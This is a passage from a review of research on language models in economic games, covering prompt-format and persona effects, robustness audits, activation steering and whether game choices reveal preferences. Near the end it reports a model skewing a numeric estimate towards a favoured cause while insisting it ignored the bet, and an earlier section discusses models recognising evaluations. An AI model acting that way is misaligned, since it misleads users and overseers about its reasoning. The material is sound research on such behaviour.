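The answer format can also change which valid answer a model gives. Wang and colleagues compared open answers with multiple choice in the dictator game, both roles of the ultimatum game, the public goods game and a game about risk. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and collected 100 valid answers per condition. The models could name any amount in the allowed range in the open version and chose from 21 options in the multiple-choice version.

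Switching to multiple choice significantly changed the average answer in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision, or 55.0%. Assigning 14 personas, which specified a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation, produced a significant change in 35.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to the answer format than to personas, but the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.084). The percentages also show only how often a change was significant, not how large it was. A persona with an assigned motive, such as selfishness, would probably have had a much stronger effect than most of these 14.

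In the ultimatum game, some of the format's effect was unavoidable. As the responder, GPT-4o had always said it would accept as little as $1, but the multiple-choice options went up in steps of $5, so it could no longer give that answer. The public goods game is a better test of the format because its 21 options covered every whole number from 0 to 20.

In another task, each model made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts or two people. The researchers scored how consistent the choices were with any stable set of preferences, with 1 as a perfect score. Multiple choice left GPT-4o and DeepSeek close to 1 but lowered Llama's score for decisions about risk from 0.953 to 0.853, and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902. Asking for all 25 decisions in one reply lowered Qwen's score much further, to 0.739. A small model's different answer under a new format may therefore reflect confusion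 rather than a different preference. The personas had no significant effect on consistency.

Personas did affect preferences, and occupations did so in 48.3% of cases, compared with 26.3% for the other personas. The occupational prompts named a job and listed its typical tasks, without telling the model to be ruthless or generous. This is some evidence that a job's associations alone can change a model's choices, although a long list of tasks also changes the prompt far more than a single word for gender does.

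### Robustness audits

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should claim no more from a simulation than their checks support. To organise these checks, they propose TRAILS (*Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations*), which lists 13 aspects of a simulation that a researcher could vary. Five concern presentation, such as the order of instructions, and eight concern the simulation itself, such as the length of the agents' memory.

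They also propose an audit card with five steps:

1. State the claim, and what would have to stay the same for it to survive.
2. List the changes to test, and say whether each one corresponds to something that matters in the real phenomenon.
3. Fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for success before looking at the results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of every effect.
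5. Classify the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive.

The second step determines how to interpret a failure. Ye and colleagues treat the 19.3-point difference for GPT-5.2 as a reason to state the game's wording whenever one describes the model's cooperation, because wording can matter to people. They treat the 75.2-point difference as proof that the claim "these agents cooperate stably" depends on the implementation, since no theory of cooperation depends on bullet points. They reach no clear verdict on the 6.2-point difference for history layout because they hadn't set the tolerance needed to judge it. They acknowledge in the earlier paper that their examples are not preregistered audits.

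At this step, a researcher who dislikes a result can also classify the prompt change that produced it as a meaningful social condition, and so narrow the claim instead of abandoning it. Writing down the classification in advance, as the card requires, limits this, but the classification still depends on judgement.

Repeating an audit may also give different results about which settings matter. Both papers simulate a social network of 100 interacting agents with fixed opinions and measure how strongly agents favour others who share their opinion. In the earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five raised this measure by 0.030, while making the agents active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, the number of posts made almost no difference (0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.021), but activity had a clear effect of 0.068. Both experiments used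 30 runs per condition.

One of three objections that Ye and colleagues answer is that every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices. They agree, but reply that other fields have routines for handling this, such as rerunning an analysis under every reasonable specification. That is a good reply, and a 75-point gap from a change of layout is also larger than most effects researchers use these simulations to study.

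Another objection is that language models aren't people, so simulations should only suggest hypotheses, however robust they are. Ye and colleagues point out that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies on public health and online platforms, and argue that results deserve more weight if they pass an audit. But they accept that an audit can't show that a simulation resembles human behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a separate proposal, therefore includes realism among its six requirements and criticises simulations that are checked only against simplified mathematical models of society instead of human data.

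The last objection is that checking alternative settings takes too much work. Ye and colleagues reply that exploratory work needs only modest checks, and that researchers can start with the settings most likely to affect their claim and should say which ones they left untested. For a simple game, the checks take little work anyway. Testing three persona layouts in self-play takes 3 × 30 × 10 × 2 = 1,800 answers per model. Combining them with all three game wordings and all four history layouts would take 21,600. Unlike changing one thing at a time, that larger experiment would also show whether the list still destroys cooperation under the moral wording.

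## What changes inside the model

A selfish persona could make a model give less because the word "selfish" makes small numbers more likely in that prompt. Or it could set an internal variable that the model also uses in other games and under other wordings. Choices alone rarely show which explanation is right, but researchers can download open-weight models and read or change the numbers inside them as they run. Most of the models studied this way have 7 to 14 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

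### Activations and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer computes new lists from these. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, and the difference between two lists is a direction in that space.

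To find a direction for altruism, researchers give a model the same questions with altruistic and with selfish instructions, average the activations in each case and subtract. Most of what the activations encode about the questions themselves cancels out. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, write the direction *x* at a given layer as

*x* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*P*ᵢ − *N*ᵢ)

where *P*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the activations for the altruistic and the selfish response in pair *i*, and *n* is the number of pairs. Activation steering adds a multiple of this direction to the model's activations *a* while it generates an answer:

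new activations = *a* + *βx*

If each token had only two numbers, averages of (2, 5) and (1, 7) would give *x* = (1, −2). Steering with *β* = 2 would change activations of (3, 3) to (5, −1) without changing the prompt, and the later layers would compute from the new values. A positive *β* pushes the model towards altruism and a negative one away from it.

### Changing one word in the dictator game

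Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divide $100 with another player. The prompt began with either "You are a generous decision maker" or "You are a selfish decision maker" and was otherwise identical. On average, the model gave away 49.1% as a generous player and 22.1% as a selfish one. Without either adjective it gave 46.4%, so nearly all of the difference came from "selfish".

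The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the word changed. This second network rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. They repeated the comparison with eight variants of the prompts, such as "egoistic" for "selfish" or $20 for $100, and kept the features that shifted the same way every time. From these they took the 2,048 with the largest shifts, out of more than eight million. Most were in the middle layers.

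They also checked which other tasks activated these features. A group of 328 was relatively more active on multi-step problems such as arithmetic, and a group of 327 on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. They then kept the generous prompt but gave selected features the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing the first group lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing the second group lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6.

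Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined both groups into one steering direction and used it with no persona in the prompt. The effect carried over to other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. Contributions in a public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game changed in the same directions.

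Steering towards "generosity" raised the minimum offer that the model would accept as an ultimatum responder, whereas a generous responder should accept less. This suggests that the direction doesn't exactly represent generosity. A concern for equal splits would explain the result, and so would a push towards larger numbers, because every game asked for a whole number and the generous answer was always the larger one. Some of the features directly make words such as "zero", "split" and "50" more likely, so steering may partly work by inserting the answer.

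The researchers used three arithmetic puzzles to test whether steering affects numbers in general, and the model's answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has a correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a free choice. A better test would have the model state how much it will keep. Steering towards generosity should lower that number, while a push towards larger numbers would raise it.

### When reasons and choices come apart

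Sun and Zhang built their steering directions for Qwen2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas unrelated to economic games. They combined each dilemma with five altruistic and five selfish instructions, and steered at layer 20. In the dictator game, average giving rose from $15 out of $100 without steering to $55 at *β* = 3. Since the direction came from ordinary advice about helping people, an association with the game's wording can't easily explain the increase.

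Steering away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects than steering toward it. Below *β* = −2, offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model. Strong steering also damaged the model's writing, sometimes making it switch between English and Chinese, so its choices at extreme settings are weak evidence of its motives. Experimenters also can't assume that a prompt with no persona falls halfway between two opposite ones. Without instructions, Qwen's responses resembled those it gave under selfish instructions, whereas Llama without a persona behaved almost like its generous version.

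Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how altruistic each response was. These ratings often changed more than the choices did. In one game, the tested model had caused the other player to lose $100 and had to decide how much to pay in compensation. Raising *β* from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

Forgiveness ratings and choices diverged more sharply when the model was steered towards forgiveness. The ratings rose in every game, but choices became less forgiving in the trust games, in a game about costly punishment and in a game about choosing a partner. After a betrayal in the trust game, the strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious amount, around $30. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and point out what it might gain by investing.

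This may be because the researchers built the steering direction by averaging activations over whole written responses, after instructions such as "Your responses should emphasize forgiveness and second chances". The direction may therefore capture a forgiving tone better than forgiving play. Selfish personas likewise changed small models' justifications in the ultimatum game more consistently than their decisions to accept or reject. Anyone who judges a steered model by its explanations could be wrong even about whether steering increased or decreased a behavior.

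Sun and Zhang also built directions for what the model expects of others, and asked it to predict how much the other player would give. These directions changed its predictions more than the directions for its own altruism and forgiveness did, so the model's expectations of others seem to be partly separate from its own traits. This could help with the old question about the Community Game, because an experimenter could measure whether a friendly name shifts a model's activations along the direction for its own altruism, the direction for expected altruism, or both.

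### Beliefs about the opponent

*The Memory Curse* found that removing written reasoning can change how much a model cooperates, but that doesn't show when the choice forms. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tracked this sentence by sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round.

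The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies is the opponent using, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows how far into the reasoning the belief about the opponent typically settled, and compares the model's answers before any reasoning with those at the end:

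| Opponent | Belief settles at | Opponent identified correctly | Probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Random | 67% | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 82% | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 88% | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The choice settled later than the belief, typically 98% of the way through. For all five opponents, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. In one round against the program that always cooperates, the model's belief about the opponent settled about halfway through, and the probability of defecting rose sharply within about five sentences.

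This process went wrong against tit-for-tat. With a 70% chance of another round, cooperating throughout earns 10 points on average and defecting throughout earns about 7.3. But once the model defected, tit-for-tat copied it, and a record of mutual defections looks the same as a record against a program that always defects. The model increasingly concluded that it faced such a program and kept defecting. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had the right one earlier in its reasoning. Cooperating once would have let the model distinguish the two opponents, though it would have scored 1 point less in that round.

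However, the beliefs don't account for all the defection. Defecting is the best reply to the first three opponents in the table, so the last column shows that reasoning made the model defect far more against each of them. The probability of defecting against tit-for-tat also rose, from 29% to 65%. It rose even against the random opponent, which the model rarely identified. Reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to defect in general, and its belief about the opponent seems to have strengthened or weakened that tendency. The researchers didn't change the beliefs directly, so the record of past rounds may have influenced the belief and the choice separately.

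They also looked for words that the inner layers made likely but that the model never wrote. In 74% of rounds, words related to "exploit" were among the top 20 candidates at some point in the reasoning but did not appear in the text. This criterion is easy to meet, because the researchers checked 20 candidates at every token. Still, these words were more common against the program that always cooperates than against the one that always defects, as expected if they reflect the game. Counting words in written reasoning, as *The Memory Curse* did, may therefore miss some of what affects a choice.

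In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) directly changed beliefs about the opponent in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained a simple formula to estimate an opponent's strategy from a model's activations, and its estimates were more accurate than those the models stated. They then used the formula to steer the activations toward a target strategy. In repeated two-action games, this brought the model's play closer to how it plays against that strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. So these beliefs affect choices, but not strongly. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief decoded from its activations.

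### Whether prompts use the same directions

The evidence for a reusable internal variable is reasonably good. Zhang and colleagues set features to values that the personas had produced, and this changed giving. The resulting direction also worked in other games. Sun and Zhang found that prompting with altruistic instructions was enough to move Qwen's activations along the altruism direction in their games. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the effects of steering and of persona examples in the prompt add up predictably, as they would if both raised the probability of the same underlying persona.

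Still, a direction that changes a model's choices may not be the one a prompt uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested steering in a Qwen and a Llama model on two simple language tasks, changing verbs to the past tense and translating into Spanish. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that a suitable prompt typically produced at the same point. When scaled down to the size of that change, they had almost no effect, so steering can evidently produce the same answer as a prompt through a different mechanism.

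*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes for empathy in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Three directions reliably changed how empathetic the replies were, but they accounted for only about 3% of the change in activations that personas caused. That is still well above the less than 0.1% that three random directions among roughly 4,000 dimensions would capture. A persona also changes style and topic, which may have nothing to do with empathy, but most of what it does inside these models remains unexplained.

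The standard method can also find a direction that has little effect on the model's choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, extracted a direction in Llama-3-8B that controlled choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Fixing the activations' position along it at different values moved the probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. When they repeated the extraction with new prompts, they got a direction almost at right angles to the first, and fixing the position along it never raised cooperation above 51%.

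Their first direction doesn't promote cooperation in general either. In the stag hunt, where two players can catch a stag only together, pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction made it more likely to hunt a hare alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model's inner layers also showed a late surge towards cooperation, which disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square. Explanations based on wording and on internal variables are therefore compatible, since particular words can set the variable.

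A direction may not represent a preference, even if a prompt affects choices through it. It could represent the character the prompt describes, the usual answer to a question about sharing, or a way of writing. To find out how much of a persona's effect depends on a direction, a researcher could leave the persona in the prompt, remove the change it causes along that direction, and measure how much of the effect disappears. Removing an equally large change along a random direction would be a control. Running this test on the same persona written as a paragraph and as a list would also show whether layout affects choices through that direction.

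## What game choices can show about a model's preferences

Researchers can look inside only some models, so most claims about preferences rest on choices alone. Suppose a model cooperates in 80% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| How the model acts under a prompt | "It cooperates in 80% of games with this prompt" | Many answers to the prompt, and many wordings if the claim covers more than one |
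| What the model prefers | "It cares about the other player's payoff" | Choices that follow the outcomes across wordings and games, and tests that rule out other explanations |
| How people would act | "Most people would cooperate here" | Data from people in the same game or a closely related one |

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, uses a strict standard under which a test measures an attribute only if the system has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. By this standard, a cooperation rate measures a model's concern for others only if the model has something that works like concern, and more of it would raise the rate. The claim that a model can predict human players doesn't have to meet this standard, since a model could predict them well without preferring anything itself.

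### Details the model fills in

A prompt never describes a whole situation, so when an experimenter changes one detail, the model may also change its assumptions about what the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found an example of this in shopping decisions. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price, and put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as the price rose, while the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

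The experiment was supposed to change only the price, but the model seems to have treated the price as a clue about the shop. When the researchers had it fill in missing details, a higher price led it to assume that the customer had paid more last time, that a rival product cost more, and that the product had longer left before it expired. These things may well go together in real shops.

The researchers wanted P(buy | do(price)), which in the notation of causal inference is the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price from outside. A model could equally read the prompt as a request for P(buy | price), the chance of a purchase when a customer happens to find that price. The two probabilities differ, so no model can give both correctly from the same prompt.

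Adding the missing details to the prompt caused a new problem. When the prompt stated the price of a rival drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers are far less rigid. In another test, adding facts about each customer improved the predictions at first and then made them worse.

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price is randomly drawn. This reduced the prediction error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still very large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may explain some of the improvement. A model in that role forecasts other people's choices, so this version of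 the remedy can't measure the model's own preferences.

Horton and colleagues reply that the problem is external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to other settings. The experimenter assigned the prices at random, so the experiment correctly measures the effect of changing that prompt. In their simulation of an employer hiring a dishwasher, a minimum wage had a larger effect when the prompt stated a reference wage of $12. They suspect that without that reference, the model inferred a going rate from the wages the applicants asked for, and that a human manager would do the same.

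The reply is enough for a claim about how the model acts under a prompt, but for the other two claims it only renames the problem. Gui and Toubia's human participants also had to fill in missing details, and their demand curve still sloped downwards. But their task was easier in one respect, because each person saw all 40 products at random prices and could have noticed that the prices were arbitrary, whereas the model saw one product at a time.

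The same thing can happen in a game, where a new name or a larger prize may also suggest different players. An experimenter could keep the model in the role of a player but tell it that a coin toss decided whether the game was called the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. The name would then be no evidence about who had organised the game or why, though it could still affect what the players expect of each other if both see it.

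### Games the model already knows

The prisoner's dilemma and its textbook solution appear often in the text that models are trained on. A model might defect because it has memorized the solution, or cooperate because it has memorized accounts of people cooperating.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, tested whether models could recognize a game from its prompt. They used the prompt from an experiment in which pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same name and the whole population gradually settles on one. They showed it to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the options would prevent recognition, because the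 rules alone are enough to identify the game.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiments, argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a model can recognise a game without playing it from memory. Every name in their game is equally good, so remembering a solution wouldn't help the agents choose one. Small groups that stuck to a different name also overturned an established one, which shouldn't happen if the agents were playing from memory.

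That is a good defence of coordination games, but it doesn't apply to games with a famous answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues make this point about the ultimatum game. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models' explanations cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. These explanations don't prove that the literature influenced the choices, since a question about the literature may prompt a model to mention it even if it had no influence.

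Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tried to keep models from recognizing the game by calling the actions blue and yellow and never naming the game. This usefully removes the associations of "cooperate" and "defect", but the prompt still lists the payoffs, which are enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma. The models Robinson and Burden tested often named the game even in stories that gave no numbers.

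Disguising simpler games also seems to make little difference. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe and Nim so that the positions and moves looked unfamiliar but the game was the same. Models played about as well as under the original rules, and they often identified the game in their written reasoning.

Horton and colleagues think memorisation is harmful only when it is shallow. They compare a student who has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma with one who has learned what an equilibrium is and can find it in a new game. The main patterns in their own simulation of attitudes to price rises held up when they translated it into ten languages and had GPT-4 write new versions, some designed to produce different answers.

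Keeping a game's familiar look but changing its solution is a better test than disguising the game. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always earns more. If mutual cooperation gives each player 6 instead of 3, and a lone cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. A model that switches from defecting to cooperating when the payoffs change is at least responding to them. One that defects in both versions has probably recalled the answer to the famous game or misread the numbers, the kind of mistake GPT-3.5 made in Lorè and Heydari's experiment.

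### Knowing that it is a test

People sometimes behave as they think an experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. A model could do the same if it guesses what an exercise measures and changes its choice as a result. Asking whether it does this is more useful than asking whether it can tell that the prompt is an exercise, since a payoff table and a request for JSON make that obvious.

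The most relevant recent figures come from a task outside game theory. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 models cues about preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and checked how often their written reasoning treated the situation as an evaluation. The rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the models. It averaged 2.7% with cues in the user's message and 0.9% with cues in a tool's output, and excluding the cases where a model treated the situation as an evaluation hardly changed the study's main result. These low rates are mildly reassuring, but they include only suspicions that a model wrote down.

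Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose one task from each pair and then do it. They acknowledge that recent models often recognise evaluations, but think this should matter less in their experiment because the choice has a consequence, in that the model has to do the task, and because it is far from obvious which choice would look good. Neither reason applies to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the points are worthless and a model can look kind by cooperating or clever by defecting.

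An experimenter could measure the demand effect by telling the model in some prompts that the study is about strategic skill, and in the rest that it is about concern for others. If cooperation differs greatly between the two groups, the model's choices in an unexplained game probably depend on which purpose it infers. Both statements would need careful wording, because the model could also take either one as an instruction about how to play.

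### Stated goals, worthless points and forced choices

Many prompts give the model a goal. If the instruction is to "maximise your points" and the model defects, it may be doing as instructed, as it does when told to play a selfish persona. If it cooperates in a single-round game, it has either ignored the instruction or made a mistake, and neither is clear evidence of kindness.

Gao and Raffo's prompt makes the model's choices difficult to interpret. They tell the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and that its only aim should be to maximise its total points over all rounds. A model that cooperates might be imitating an imperfect human, pursuing a long-run strategy or favouring cooperation for its own sake.

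Leaving out the goal solves only part of the problem, because the prompt then doesn't specify what the points are for. The model might treat them as money, as a score in a contest or as a measure of how well the group is doing. Still, a prompt with no stated goal is better for studying preferences, as long as the experimenter also tries several explanations of what the points mean.

Economists usually pay people according to their choices because hypothetical choices can differ from real ones. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model has to do what it chose. A game could do this too by letting the model use its points to influence its next task. That would work only if the model believed the offer and cared about the task, and researchers would need to test each condition separately.

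Most experiments also force a choice. A model with no preference between the options still has to name one, and it may pick by position or label. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose the option there at least about 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. The researchers randomised the order of the options and estimated this bias separately, so it didn't count as a preference for a task.

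In Gao and Raffo's game, blue was always the cooperative action and came first in the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B chose it in all 100 rounds, with both a fixed partner and changing partners. This could be unconditional cooperation or a habit of answering "B". Swapping the colours would help distinguish the two, and adding a "no preference" option would show whether the model still favours one action when it doesn't have to choose.

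### Choices that reverse when the labels change

Even when these problems are dealt with, researchers disagree about whether a model's choices can reveal preferences at all. Sceptics start from the effects of wording. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving humans over animals. Many of these preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Rephrasing the instruction "Respond with one word only" as a question also changed some judgements.

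The sceptic argues that a preference ranks outcomes, so if the choice reverses while the outcomes stay the same, something other than a ranking of outcomes must have decided it. This is convincing for the choices that reverse, but weaker as an argument that a model has no preferences at all, because a label can also tip a model that is nearly indifferent. If changing the label moves the rate at which a model picks an option from 52% to 48%, that is very little evidence, whereas a change from 95% to 5% would be serious evidence against a preference.

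GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98% to 23% when its persona was reformatted as a list, which looks like the reversal of a strong preference. But copies of the model may have enlarged the drop by reacting to each other's earlier choices, so their first-round choices would be a fairer test. Changes in wording can also give a model a relevant reason to choose differently. A model that cooperates with allies but not with enemies may have a consistent preference about whom to help, so a shift in its choices is evidence of inconsistency only when the new wording leaves everything relevant the same.

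### Preferences that depend on the role

On another view, it makes little sense to ask what a model prefers without saying which character it is playing. The same network can play a helpful assistant, a ruthless trader or a villain, each with its own fairly stable preferences. On this view, researchers should measure the assistant's preferences, because developers train the model to play that character and users normally interact with it.

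Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such preferences inside Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. The probe still tracked the choices when the prompt and situation changed, and in Gemma, steering the model by shifting its activations along the probe's direction changed the choices. A probe trained only on the assistant persona could also be used to predict and steer the choices of other personas, including an evil one that tended to like what the assistant disliked.

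This suggests that the personas share some of the mechanism for representing an option as attractive, and that each persona helps determine which options are represented that way. The result fits the role-based view well and explains how preferences can change completely with a persona and still have a real effect on choices. It also partly answers the sceptic, because a variable that predicts choices across many prompts is not just a product of one prompt's wording.

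However, the assistant character also varies. Companies give it different standing instructions, and the wording of a prompt can matter even when it includes no persona. Models also differ from one another without a persona. Llama's choices are then close to those of its generous version, and Qwen's are close to those of its selfish one. Researchers therefore need to measure each model's default over a range of ordinary prompts, rather than assume that all models share a neutral one.

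Wang and colleagues doubt that the assistant role fully explains models' choices. The models they tested were more likely to pick the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, even with the amount of output held equal. A perfectly helpful assistant shouldn't care whether the work is tedious. But developers build the assistant character from human writing, in which people often complain about boring work, so that character could easily include a dislike of tedium.

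### Fitting a utility function to many choices

A third approach looks for order in a large number of choices. *Utility* is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), 23 models repeatedly chose between two described outcomes, and the researchers fitted utilities to the results. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcomes *i* and *j* have average utilities *μ*ᵢ and *μ*ⱼ and variances *σ*ᵢ² and *σ*ⱼ², the probability of choosing *i* is

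P(*i* over *j*) = Φ[(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ) / √(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *i* about 84% of the time. When the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers held back, the choices are following something like a single ranking.

Larger models fitted this description better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Wang and colleagues found the same trend for questions that the models then had to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's general ability and its rate of cycles. The evidence is weaker for work tasks. After they left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation was only −0.25 and no longer significant.

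Even when a model ranks options consistently, it can be unclear which feature of the options it prefers. The strongest preference in Wang and colleagues' question experiment was for "leisure" questions, which ask for the kind of reflective essay that models write when told to write anything. But a language model wrote these questions, while Quora users wrote all the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. Some of the preference for leisure questions may therefore come from how well they were written. The researchers acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain some of their results.

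Games allow a stricter check because the payoffs are numbers. Suppose a player values each of the other player's points at *w* times one of its own. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, it should always cooperate if *w* is above 2/3, like the ally discussed earlier. If *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, it should defect against cooperators but cooperate with defectors, because cooperating then gives the other player 4 more points and itself only 1 fewer.

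Hardly anyone plays like that. A player who does the opposite and rewards cooperation must also have a preference for fairness or reciprocity, or some other reason for its choices. Equal splits in the dictator game raise the same problem, because a player with *w* below 1 should keep all the money and one with *w* above 1 should give it all away. An "altruism score" from one game is therefore a poor summary of a player's preferences, and a utility function should be called one only if the same weights predict choices in several games.

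Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They fitted weights for the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, separately for 15 choice tests (ten established and five new) and for three games about public goods and shared resources. Their formula also allows for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action, so it doesn't treat every poor move as a preference.

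When the models had no persona, the choice tests suggested that all three value a partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games the weight they placed on it was close to zero. Concern for the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games. Someone who relied on the choice tests alone would have greatly overestimated how altruistically these models play.

This mismatch is especially hard to explain away in the final rounds, where the models still took more for themselves than their earlier answers predicted. The prompt had told the model what rule its partner followed, and no later rounds remained, so the model was choosing between known or calculable results for itself, its partner and the environment, much as it had in the choice tests. Models may act as competitors when a choice is presented as a game and as donors when it is presented as an allocation.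 Presenting the same final-round options both ways would test this.

The results from the games were more consistent with one another. A formula fitted to one game kept some of its predictive value in the other two. This is evidence of stable tendencies across several games, though not across every situation where people might speak of altruism.

### Whether preferences predict other behaviour

A preference that matters to a model should affect its behavior outside the questions used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect the quality of models' work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work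 won a competition. The model ranked that outcome high in one version of the request and low in the other.

Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well. The work got worse when the promised outcome was chosen to be harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of preferences that motivate a model elsewhere.

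That is a fair warning, but the result doesn't show that the preferences are empty. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving the lives of people from a country the model ranked lower. A conscientious assistant might also do its best work whoever benefits, just as a translator can prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The models also may not have believed the sponsor was real.

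Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' preferences had more influence when their answers directly decided the outcome. A user asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that a bet would send money to a good cause or a bad one, depending on whether the estimate was above or below a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was under 40 million. In its reasoning, the model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

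In another of their tests, models had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. Several models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. These results are better evidence of a preference than most game choices, because the prompt asked for accuracy or randomness and the preference interfered with that. However, Betley and colleagues infer some of the values from the same behaviour they are trying to explain, and they describe many of the biases as small. They also don't assume that a model pursues a value in every context.

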